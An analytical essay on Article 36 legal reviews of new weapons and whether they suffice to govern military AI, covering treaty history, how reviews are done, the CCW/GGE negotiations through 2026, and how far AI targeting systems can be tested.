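# Article 36 weapons reviews as a way to govern military AI

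## What Article 36 requires and how a weapons review works

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to which governments added two protocols in 1977. Additional Protocol I covers international armed conflicts, and more than 170 states have joined it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires each of these states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law before its forces use it. Lawyers call this check a weapons review or a legal review.

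The duty to review new weapons is decades older than today's military AI, but it is now central to the debate over how to govern that technology. Armed forces are developing autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening, and software that proposes targets to human commanders. Some governments and lawyers hold that weapons reviews, done well, are the main tool for governing such systems. Others want better reviews, or a new treaty. Judging between these positions requires a fairly exact understanding of what the duty demands, which is easiest to get by looking first at weapons without AI.

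### Origins

Article 36, a single sentence, requires a state to work out whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or "any other rule of international law" that applies to that state. This duty applies from the first "study" through to "acquisition or adoption".

Article 36 has one forerunner in treaty law. At a military commission held in St Petersburg in 1868 on Russia's proposal, the participating states gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams, on the ground that such arms uselessly add to the suffering of men already disabled. They also kept open the option of further agreements as science changed the armament of troops, with joint talks to follow once someone had drawn up "a precise proposition". No state promised to examine its own weapons. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*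 (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) counts the clause on further agreements as the first reference in an international instrument to the legal assessment of emerging military technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) finds a review obligation in the clause, which is more than the text supports.

States made that promise in the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, sent governments a draft in June 1973, and a diplomatic conference worked on it from 1974 to 1977, according to the introduction to Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (1987). Sweden and the United States (which is not a party to the Protocol) had already set up their own formal reviews in 1974. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, explains that the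 drafters wanted to make two kinds of evasion harder. Rules on how soldiers may use weapons tempt states to develop weapons with different capabilities, and bans on named types tempt them to argue that a given weapon falls outside the definition. Both would be harder if each state had to check its own projects against the law during development.

Some delegates proposed that the Protocol itself create an international committee to assess the legality of weapons, but the proposal failed and the task stayed with each state. McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed land equipment, thought that was the right outcome. He argued in 2003 that reviews work only when they are part of the procurement process, and that a uniform procedure would fit badly with the different ways in which states buy weapons. An international body would also need performance data that states guard closely, and "such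 disclosure at an international level simply will not happen". He was writing as a practitioner, and his arguments do not establish why the delegates gave up. The secrecy point is still hard to answer, but leaving reviews to states means that the government that wants a weapon also judges whether it may have it.

The conference left bans on particular conventional weapons to later talks, which produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. States now discuss autonomous weapons under that treaty.

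### The wording, phrase by phrase

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so the duty to review covers every stage before it enters service. In the ICRC's guide for reviewers, Lawand and colleagues advise a state that builds a weapon to review it at the design stage, again during prototype testing, and in any case before signing a production contract. They advise a state that buys a weapon to finish its review before signing the purchase agreement. They recommend early review partly because it can save a state years of spending on something it may not lawfully use. Buchan reads "study" widely, to include research that a state pays a company or university to do. On his reading, it also covers a surveillance tool built for the police once officials decide on a military application. He accepts that the first review of an idea can be light. Private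 firms developing weapons for the open market are a harder case, because Article 36 binds only states. On Buchan's reading, the host state's duty begins when it scrutinises the weapon, for example when considering an export licence.

A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state in question, so a gun that one army has fired for decades is new to another army now buying it. McClelland argues that the duty does not cover weapons already in service when a state joined the Protocol. An upgrade needs a fresh review if it alters the weapon's function, but not if it only makes the weapon lighter. Lawand and colleagues add that joining a treaty that may affect a weapon the state already owns also triggers a review. McclelLand also argues that legal monitoring should continue after a weapon enters service, since some systems last more than 15 or 20 years and the law can change in that time.

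The Protocol defines none of the terms in "weapon, means or method of warfare", so the definitions come from practice and commentary. Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument that can carry out an attack, which IHL defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Many states extend the term to weapon systems, including components that are integral to the attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for instance, hold that a reviewer of a missile system must also consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it.

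A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. McClelland, who proposed this definition, gives the example of a mine-clearing vehicle. Under his distinction for communications equipment, which is still useful, a system falls within Article 36 if it analyses target data and offers a targeting solution, but not if it only passes data along or displays where units are on a map.

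A method of warfare is the general way in which forces use a weapon or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by drone swarm. Writers disagree about how much operational detail the term covers. Lawand and colleagues include tactics and rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. McClelland excludes both because they vary with each operation and no reviewer could anticipate them. But he lets a reviewer comment on future rules of engagement where a weapon's characteristics warrant it, so the two positions are closer in practice than they look.

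Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances," so the answer isn't limited to yes or no. Few weapons are unlawful however an army uses them; poison is the standard example. Many more are lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, and the reviewer has to identify those settings.

A reviewer judges a weapon by its "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every misuse, a limit that Lawand and colleagues take from the ICRC's own commentary on the Protocol. Without this limit, the task could become endless and no weapon would ever pass, since a soldier can turn any rifle on civilians. But the review then depends heavily on the use the armed forces declare. If they describe that use too narrowly, or it changes once the weapon is in the field, the approval no longer matches how the weapon is used. Lawand and colleagues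 therefore call for a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects.

The phrase "any other rule of international law" extends the review beyond IHL. Buchan includes human rights law, environmental law and any arms treaties the state has joined. He excludes tests of ethics, cost or military efficiency, which Article 36 does not require, though a government may well want to run them.

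Each state reviews a weapon against the law that binds that state, so two states can examine the same weapon carefully and reach different results. A party to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has to reject a mine that a state outside the convention might approve. A buyer therefore cannot rely on the seller's review, especially since the buyer may plan to use the weapon in ways the seller never considered. Manufacturers also make what McClelland calls "impressive assertions" about accuracy and even legality, which someone else has to check. Lawand and colleagues tell buyers to obtain all the relevant data before buying. McClelland is less hopeful that they will get it, since sellers hold back test reports to protect intellectual property and national security. He would accept less documentation, combined with some testing of the seller's claims.

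### A review, step by step

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review procedure. Lawand and colleagues set out one, based on comments from government experts in ten countries and the published procedures of six states, which is a small sample for a manual addressed to all states.

Someone must first tell the reviewer about the project, which can fail to happen if the people managing it don't know a review is required. McClelland notes that the officers and officials who manage weapons projects may change posts every two or three years, so each new arrival needs to be told about the requirement. Once the reviewer knows about the project, they start by using the definitions above to decide whether the duty applies.

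Next the reviewer looks for a specific ban or restriction in the treaties the state has joined and in customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Among other things, customary law bans the use of poison, biological and chemical weapons, bullets that expand in the body, and lasers designed to blind permanently. If a ban covers every use of the weapon, the weapon fails the review and the reviewer can stop.

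If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewer turns to the general rules that apply to every weapon. One of these protects combatants by forbidding weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning more harm than the military purpose calls for. In the 1990s the ICRC used data from its hospitals to propose a medical test for this rule. A weapon would fail if, for instance, its design led to the death of more than 25% of victims in the field or more than 5% in hospital, or if its effects had no proven treatment. Government experts who met in Switzerland in January 2001 criticised the scheme. Their main legal objection, McClelland reports, was that it measured the injury but ignored the military need for the weapon, which has to be known before an injury can be called superfluous. Reviewers therefore still have to judge the injury against the military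 need.

A second general rule protects civilians by forbidding weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or because they cannot limit the weapons' effects as the law requires. The standard varies with the type of weapon. As McClelland points out, nobody expects an artillery shell to be as accurate as a sniper's rifle. A third rule protects the natural environment by forbidding a weapon if the harm it is meant or expected to do there is at once severe, long-lasting and spread over a wide area.

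Three more rules concern the conduct of attacks. Distinction requires forces to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require forces to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm even when that harm would not be excessive. Compliance with all three depends on circumstances that a reviewer in an office cannot see. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland. With the same weapon, her attack is probably indiscriminate if she has only heard rustling, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an attack planned from those trees.

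Commanders therefore apply these rules to each attack. The reviewer can instead assess whether the weapon could be used lawfully in the situations its users can foresee. Lawand and colleagues give the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a commander could hardly fire at a target among civilians without breaking at least one of the rules. A weapon can pass this modest test and still be difficult to use lawfully in many places, so reviewers can attach conditions to its use.

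If no existing rule covers a weapon, Lawand and colleagues say a reviewer should, as a last check, test it directly against the Martens clause. The clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Buchan, however, finds no support in state practice for treating the clause as a free-standing test and sees it as an aid to interpreting other rules. The disagreement matters little for most conventional weapons, but it matters a good deal if the objection to a weapon is that no human decides whom it kills.

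A weapons review draws on evidence from several professions. The reviewer needs a technical description of the weapon, figures for its accuracy and failure rate, the area it covers, the wounds it causes and whether a field hospital could treat them, and any lasting damage to the environment. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden assigned reviews to committees, whose members can include military doctors and engineers. Australia and the United States assigned them to a senior legal officer who consults such experts as needed. McClelland also lists evidence that armies produce for their own purposes. Before an army buys new equipment, analysts often test it in simulated battles to see how much it improves on the old, and the lawyer can use the results to measure military advantage. If a weapon injures people in a new way, there may be no medical evidence of its effects, but research into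 protecting the army's own troops from it can provide some.

The reviewer can then approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for design changes, or reject it. Lawand and colleagues hold that, as a matter of law, the project should stop if the reviewer finds the weapon illegal. In practice, some reviewers can effectively veto a weapon, while others only advise. Conditions go into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures, because troops work from those documents.

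### Incendiary weapons as an example

Suppose a state wants to buy a munition that destroys fuel depots and parked vehicles by setting them on fire. The munition is a weapon and is new to this state, so the state must review it under Article 36.

Reviewers looking for specific rules would find restrictions on incendiary weapons but no general ban. A CCW protocol restricts their use, and a state that has joined it must check the purchase against its terms. Customary law, as Lawand and colleagues summarise it, requires particular care to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. It also forbids using incendiary weapons against people when a less harmful weapon could feasibly put them out of action.

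Under the general rules, the obvious concern is unnecessary suffering, because of the injuries burns cause. But that rule protects people, so it doesn't restrict burning an empty truck. The reviewer also needs to know how far the fire is likely to spread, since a fire that nobody can contain may have indiscriminate effects.

If the answers are satisfactory, the munition is lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, and the reviewer must turn that finding into an instruction. Buchan would permit an autonomous incendiary weapon to be used only against unoccupied structures or vehicles. This is stricter than the customary rule, which allows use against people when no less harmful weapon would work. A reviewer who followed custom alone would write that exception into the condition. Buchan's version has a practical advantage, because nobody has to judge during an attack whether a less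 harmful weapon was available.

### The guide and its revision

Lawand and colleagues wrote the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* in 2006. Its questions about evidence fit shells and bullets better than software, and it mentions "new, advanced or emerging technologies" only in passing, in an American definition. In July 2019, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported that the ICRC was updating the guide, in part because sophisticated weapons make reviews more complex and more expensive. The article did not describe any specific change. In August 2026, the guide's web page still described the 2006 text. No revised edition has turned up, so it is not yet clear what the ICRC would change.

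## The argument for relying on reviews, and the dispute over new rules

Put together from what its defenders argue, the case for governing military AI through weapons reviews has five premises:

1. Existing international law already forbids every use of AI weapons that ought to be forbidden.
2. Article 36 makes states check new weapons against that law before fielding them.
3. This duty covers military AI.
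4. A competent reviewer can tell whether an AI system will comply with the law.
5. States carry out reviews and obey the results.

The conclusion is that reviews are the main tool for governing military AI.

Premise 2 is what Article 36 requires of the states that have joined the Protocol. Premises 3, 4 and 5 depend on how AI systems work and on what governments do. Only premise 1 concerns both what the law contains and what it should contain, and governments have been arguing about it at the UN for more than ten years.

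### A strong version and a moderate one

In its strong form, the argument is that reviews make a new treaty unnecessary. In April 2016 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, quoted one state's description of reviews as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW body that drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons, and it decides by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the view that no further legal measures are needed among the options states have put before the group.

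Some governments still hold that view. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that IHL applies fully to AI weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He wanted each state to decide how humans control such weapons. Days earlier, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye had told the GGE that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. But Russia's delegate did not mention reviews, and Türkiye has not joined the Protocol. A government can oppose a treaty without relying on reviews, so the number of states against a treaty is a poor guide to how many accept the argument above.

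In the moderate version of the argument, reviews are central but do not replace international rules. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, who research weapons reviews, defend this version in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They call reviews a potent safeguard against AI systems that no one could use lawfully, and they think states would build confidence in one another by being open about how they conduct reviews. They accept that national reviews and international measures do different jobs, but reviews would help states carry out whatever measures they agree on. That help matters more while states have no agreed way to verify one another's military AI.

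The strong version of the argument fails if the law has gaps, because even a perfect check against incomplete law lets through weapons that ought to be banned. The moderate version doesn't need premise 1, because it requires only that reviewers catch the weapons that break existing law.

### What existing law leaves open

A reviewer applies the law as it stands, so even an honest and skilled one has to approve a weapon the law permits, however many people think it should be banned. For autonomous weapons, this matters most when deciding whether a machine may target people and how much human control the law requires.

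No existing treaty bans autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC wants one that does. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which builds on a position paper of December 2025, proposes to prohibit any system that can be triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 convention. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk breaking IHL, since they might attack civilians, or fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects that armed groups and criminals might acquire them, and that police and other security forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. The ICRC renewed its call for a specific ban in December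 2026 in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on its law and policy blog.

The point about combat partly supports relying on reviews. If hardly any realistic use of a weapon is lawful, a competent reviewer can already reject it or confine it to a few settings. But a weapon that carries a serious risk of violations is not necessarily illegal. If a state declares that it will normally use the weapon only in areas it believes to be empty of civilians, the reviewer has grounds to approve it with conditions. The ICRC's worries about policing and proliferation fit even less well into a review, which does not cover what a thief or a later buyer might do with the weapon, so a ban would address harms that Article 36 largely leaves out.

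The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, because the status of other objects can change. Its example is a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while it briefly carries soldiers, but may have gone back to carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Existing law allows attacks on both kinds of target, so one state's reviewer could recommend the limit as a condition and another's could leave it out.

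States mostly agree that existing law applies to human control but disagree about what it requires. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the group's final session, records several of their positions. The ICRC's delegate argued that existing IHL rules already require humans to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack, but do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Singapore objected to a proposal that humans should stay able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation, arguing that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel held that humans can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it.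 Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural".

Suppose two reviewers examine a drone that circles for hours and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile. A reviewer who follows Israel's reading might decide that the limits set before launch supply all the human judgement the law requires. A reviewer who shares Bangladesh's concern would probably ask for more, such as a way to stop the drone when circumstances change. Both could review the drone carefully and still disagree about what the same law requires. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

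The campaign group Article 36 had raised this problem in 2016, when it argued that reviewers had no shared basis for judging autonomous weapons because states had not agreed what human control the law requires. It also considered reviews insufficient because only states thinking of acquiring such weapons would conduct them, though the consequences would reach everyone else, and other governments would have no right to see the reviews or object. It argued that small teams, mostly of lawyers, would be making decisions about the future of warfare that belong with political leaders and in talks between states. The group also observed that reviewers tend to look at one purchase at a time, often after the government has decided to make it. It was more concerned about a general shift in who controls the use of force, in which each approval could make the next one easier.

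The group is a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and its paper is advocacy. But its point about gradual change is still hard to answer, because even if every reviewer were right about their own weapon, the approvals together could change warfare in a way no government had decided on. The group's fear that work on reviews would divert effort from a treaty looks weaker in hindsight. Ten more years of talks have produced no treaty, and it is hard to see how better reviews in the meantime would have slowed them.

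### What the defenders reply

Defenders of existing law answer that its general rules already apply to every weapon, including future ones. States in the GGE accept this point. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's evolving draft of elements for an international instrument, applies IHL to past, present and future weapons. It would also prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

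General rules also avoid the disputes over definitions that McClelland linked to bans on named types of weapon. The GGE has already had one over the definition it adopted in September 2026, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts described a weapon and technological components that were "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, software and launchers, different parts may find, confirm and strike a target on different occasions. Nobody could then fix in advance which combination counts as the weapon, or be sure which parts Article 36 requires a state to review.

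This is a real drawback of new rules, but the general rules are no clearer on human control, as the GGE debate showed. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war and that bans would lose this benefit. That is a stronger objection to a total ban than to the ICRC's proposal, which would still let such systems attack missiles and tanks.

Another reply is that states would have to apply any new rule through weapons reviews anyway. This is largely true, and the campaigners agree that clear international rules would make reviews more consistent. But the reply supports only the moderate version of the argument. For instance, a review of an anti-personnel mine can follow the same procedure whether or not the state has joined the 1997 convention, but the result differs because the state's legal obligations are different.

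### The Martens clause as a test case

Defenders of premise 1 could appeal to the Martens clause, which invokes humanity and public conscience. Lawand and colleagues treat the clause as a separate test. If they are right, a reviewer could reject an autonomous weapon that targets people even if it passed every other test, and existing law would have no gap on this point. Buchan argues that the clause is not a separate test, in which case the reviewer would have to approve the weapon.

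Even on the broader reading, the reviewer needs a way to find out what public conscience dictates. Governments' views are one indication. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. But those states want new law, which suggests that many of them doubt existing law already contains the ban. The reviewer also works for the government that wants the weapon, and so is poorly placed to speak for everyone else's conscience.

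The GGE has done little to settle the matter. Its rolling text of December 2025 restated the Martens clause without explaining how to apply it, and included a separate call for "due regard for ethical considerations" when humans assess the legal effects of using these weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped the reference to ethics. A defender of the strong version who relies on the clause therefore has to let each government make a moral judgement about its own weapon, with no agreed standard. That position is much weaker than the claim that existing law already forbids what it should.

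### Reviews in the UN talks

Weapons reviews have been part of the CCW talks almost from the start. The campaign group Article 36 recorded that, at meetings in 2015, several states called for wider use of reviews and for exchanges of procedures that might lead to common standards, and six outlined their own procedures. The ICRC welcomed the interest but warned that states could not leave the fundamental questions "solely" to national reviews. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper on reviews in 2017. In 2019 the CCW states endorsed guiding principles, including Principle E, which closely follows the wording of Article 36. A proposal on good practice followed in 2022.

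These steps left the duty largely unchanged. The next opportunity to change it came in 2023, when states gave the GGE a new mandate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or something weaker. By September 2025, 42 states considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

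Under the December 2025 version of the text, states "should" conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons and of later changes that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. The text also encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. For states in the Protocol, "should" is weaker than their existing duty, although the text presented its measures as additional to existing legal obligations. Some participants in a January 2026 discussion objected that the text turned obligations into recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the GGE to delete the phrase about additional measures so that the whole section could become the basis for binding rules.

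The chair's draft for the final session replaced "should" with "must, in accordance with their legal obligations under international law". Another transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate on the draft paragraph. Ukraine denied that it would impose Article 36 on states outside the Protocol. It pointed out that some of those states have effective review procedures while some parties to the Protocol have none, and hoped the paragraph would help make reviews a general international standard. The United Kingdom wanted wording closer to Principle E and saw most value in the voluntary exchange of practice. Peru worried that the words "as appropriate" might seem to weaken the existing duty.

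The word "must" was still in the paragraph on 4 September, hours before the GGE adopted its report. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye then stated for the record that "must" reflected only each state's existing obligations, and that a state outside the Protocol was not accepting a rule of customary law by joining the consensus. On that reading, the change from "should" to "must" gives Türkiye no new duty to conduct reviews.

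The adopted report also left out measures that would have helped reviewers. At the preparatory meeting the following week, France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the text, and the United States said this was one of the subjects the group had run out of time to address. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

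Those last four terms would have pointed reviewers to properties they could ask engineers to test. But there was some case for deleting them. The United Kingdom, which was willing to keep some of them, noted that predictability, explainability and traceability have no distinct legal meaning. Utrecht University's delegate replied that the law assumes predictability even though it never uses the word, because nobody can judge whether an attack is proportionate unless they can foresee its effects.

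### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the GGE's elements. In October, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol, with a draft due in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a slower timetable that allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 but also aimed at a "draft protocol" (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

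Support for binding rules was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, though their votes did not commit them to a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

The conference nevertheless failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, called the result a minimal consensus among the convention's 128 parties. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that the conference decided on 20 November to have the GGE keep drafting an instrument until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Because the GGE decides by consensus, any state that opposes a treaty can block that recommendation.

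## Whether reviews cover AI systems and can predict what they do

While the GGE is still drafting, reviewers must judge military AI under the existing duty. Whether they can do so depends on premises 3 and 4 of the argument for relying on reviews, which are that Article 36 covers military AI and that a competent reviewer can tell whether an AI system will comply with the law.

### Which systems need a review

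The text of Article 36 doesn't limit reviews to physical objects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the weaponisation of AI, argues that weapons reviews look at intended use and foreseeable effects, so an AI system isn't exempt just because it is software. That seems right, but armies also use AI to schedule maintenance, move supplies and forecast demand for spare parts, and it would be strange to call those systems means of warfare. Reviewers therefore need a way to decide which AI systems Article 36 covers.

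Buchan tests the definitions on several Israeli systems, although Israel has not joined the Protocol and so has no duty under Article 36. Iron Dome, an air defence system, identifies incoming rockets and mortar shells, predicts whether they will hit a populated area, works out when it can intercept them safely given the falling debris, and fires. It can also redirect its interceptor in flight. Buchan counts all of this as a single weapon system because "one continuous uninterrupted chain" runs from identifying the target to engaging it. A reviewer therefore has to examine the prediction software along with the missile, which makes sense because an error in the software could leave a town undefended or drop debris on it.

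Lavender and Gospel are AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions to the humans who decide. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, while Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other officers plan the attacks. Because so many people are involved between a suggestion and an attack, it is hard to call either system part of a weapon. Buchan instead classes both as means of warfare, even though humans take the final decision, because they help the army find targets and so directly affect its offensive capability.

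Buchan says that software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the duty to review. But mapping software can meet the test Buchan quotes for surveillance systems, which is whether they collect and process information "used in the targeting process". If planners use a map to see which buildings are hospitals, a mistake in it could lead directly to an unlawful attack. Whether a mapping tool needs a review might therefore depend on whether drivers or targeting staff are using it.

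Buchan reports that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare. A US Army regulation from 1979 counted components as part of a weapon system only if they had "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. Software on an analyst's screen has no such effect, so an American version of Lavender would probably not need a weapons review. But a party to the Protocol that bought the same software would have to review it.

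The gap in coverage may be smaller in practice. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that a Pentagon directive on acquisition covers information systems as well as weapons and requires a lawyer's review. But a lawyer can confirm that a purchase complies with the law without asking how often the software identifies the wrong person.

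Even under Article 36, someone could object that Lavender's effect on an attack is indirect because it passes through several people's decisions. Klaudia Klonowska's *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2022) offers a response. As Buchan reads the chapter, it implies that such systems can be means of warfare but concludes that they are at least methods of warfare, which is enough to require a review. A related post on the ICRC's blog (2022) argues that Article 36 now covers systems that cause harm indirectly, "through a chain of effects", but not the passive collection of information. If Klonowska is right, a state cannot avoid a review on the grounds that an analyst makes decisions between the system's output and the attack. The weak point in this argument is the word "method", because writers disagree about how much of an army's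 procedure it covers.

Another solution is to base reviews on a system's functions rather than its label. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, proposes a "functional review" of autonomous weapons, in which the reviewer examines each function that the rules on targeting regulate. Goussac and Liivoja would apply the same idea to AI tools that are not weapons. The reviewer would ask whether international law regulates any of the tool's functions and, if so, whether the tool can perform them lawfully. Lavender would need a review because the rule of distinction governs the choice of targets. A warship's navigation software might need one under the law of the sea.

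This is a better guide to what could go wrong than the definitions, and it would also close the American gap. But it goes further than the words of Article 36, so a state that prefers a narrow reading is free to ignore it. Premise 3 is therefore true of autonomous weapons and, on the more persuasive reading, of software that proposes targets, but not of military AI in general.

### Reviewing software that advises people

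A reviewer examining a decision-support system needs to know how the army will check its suggestions, as well as the software's error rate. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people as targets and 50 of them are civilians. Analysts with enough time might catch 45 of these errors, leaving five civilians on the list, while rushed analysts using the same software might catch only ten, leaving 40. The reviewer may therefore need to make a minimum standard of checking a condition of approval.

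Buchan gives an example of such conditions. Israel often pairs Lavender with Where's Daddy?, a system that tracks people to their homes, where strikes are more likely to succeed than in a tunnel or bunker. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders that this creates a risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. The advice is sensible, but the rules on proportionality and precautions already require most of it, so a review that stopped there would add little.

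Engineers can also design a decision-support system with the review in mind. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian tool that alerts its operator to people and objects that forces may not attack. It detects signs such as protected symbols, surrender and injury. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework for it, partly so that it would pass an Article 36 review. They recheck the framework every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts. The developers can trace each version of the software to its training data and to its results on footage not used in training.

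People involved in the project wrote this account, and it gives no error rates. A reviewer would want those rates, because a tool meant to protect civilians can still endanger them. An operator who gets used to reliable warnings may take the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

### Why the rules on attacks move into the review

A reviewer assessing a rifle can leave distinction and proportionality to the soldiers and commanders on the spot. If an autonomous weapon selects the target, there may be nobody there to decide whether the vehicle ahead is a troop carrier or a bus, so someone has to find out beforehand how well the weapon can tell the difference.

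Copeland therefore adds a functional review to the traditional steps. The reviewer identifies the rules that govern each targeting function and the standard of compliance it must meet. Engineers then test the function in different terrain, weather and tactical scenarios within the weapon's normal or expected use. The reviewer uses the results to judge the legal risk, decide how much human control the weapon needs and confirm who is responsible for it. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano likewise argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that reviews should include the targeting rules when a system itself makes the assessments those rules require.

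Distinction is easier to test than proportionality. Engineers can show a machine thousands of vehicles already known to be military or civilian and count its mistakes. Proportionality has no agreed set of right answers to test against, because experienced commanders may disagree about whether a given number of civilian deaths would be excessive. A cautious reviewer would leave that judgement to a human, for instance by allowing the weapon to operate only for a limited time in an area where a commander has already estimated the likely harm.

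### How much testing can establish

Even for distinction, a reviewer might want a large number of tests. In an invented case, the reviewer will approve a weapon only with 95% confidence that it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones less than once in 1,000 times. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no mistakes in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. The reviewer would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or more than 4,700 if one mistake occurred.

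The trials have to be independent, so 3,000 frames from one video of one truck do not count as 3,000 trials. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. A reviewer who wanted the same assurance for daylight, darkness and snow would need 3,000 error-free trials in each. Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but Vestner and Borgesano warn that building simulations that replicate reality is still very difficult. A weapon that passes could still make nearly 20 mistakes if it encountered 20,000 civilian vehicles. The law does not set an acceptable number of mistakes, so the reviewer has to choose one.

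Buchan describes four features of AI that make test results harder to rely on. One is that many systems are "black boxes", meaning that their developers can't always explain why they act as they do. A weapon may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests, but without an explanation its success may be "more luck than judgement". For example, a system might learn to recognise soldiers partly by the vehicles they usually stood beside in its training pictures. It would do well in any test with the same pattern but badly in a car park full of shoppers. This matters most when an army wants to use the weapon somewhere new. If the tests closely match the intended use, as they might for a system that intercepts missiles over open sea, a long record of success could justify approval even though nobody can explain each decision.

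The training data can also be incomplete, artificial or biased. An AI system may then behave unpredictably in surroundings it has not encountered. More testing helps only if the testers think of the missing cases, and they may overlook the same ones as the people who collected the data. For example, a team that didn't think to include tractors in its pictures of civilian vehicles may also leave them out of the trials.

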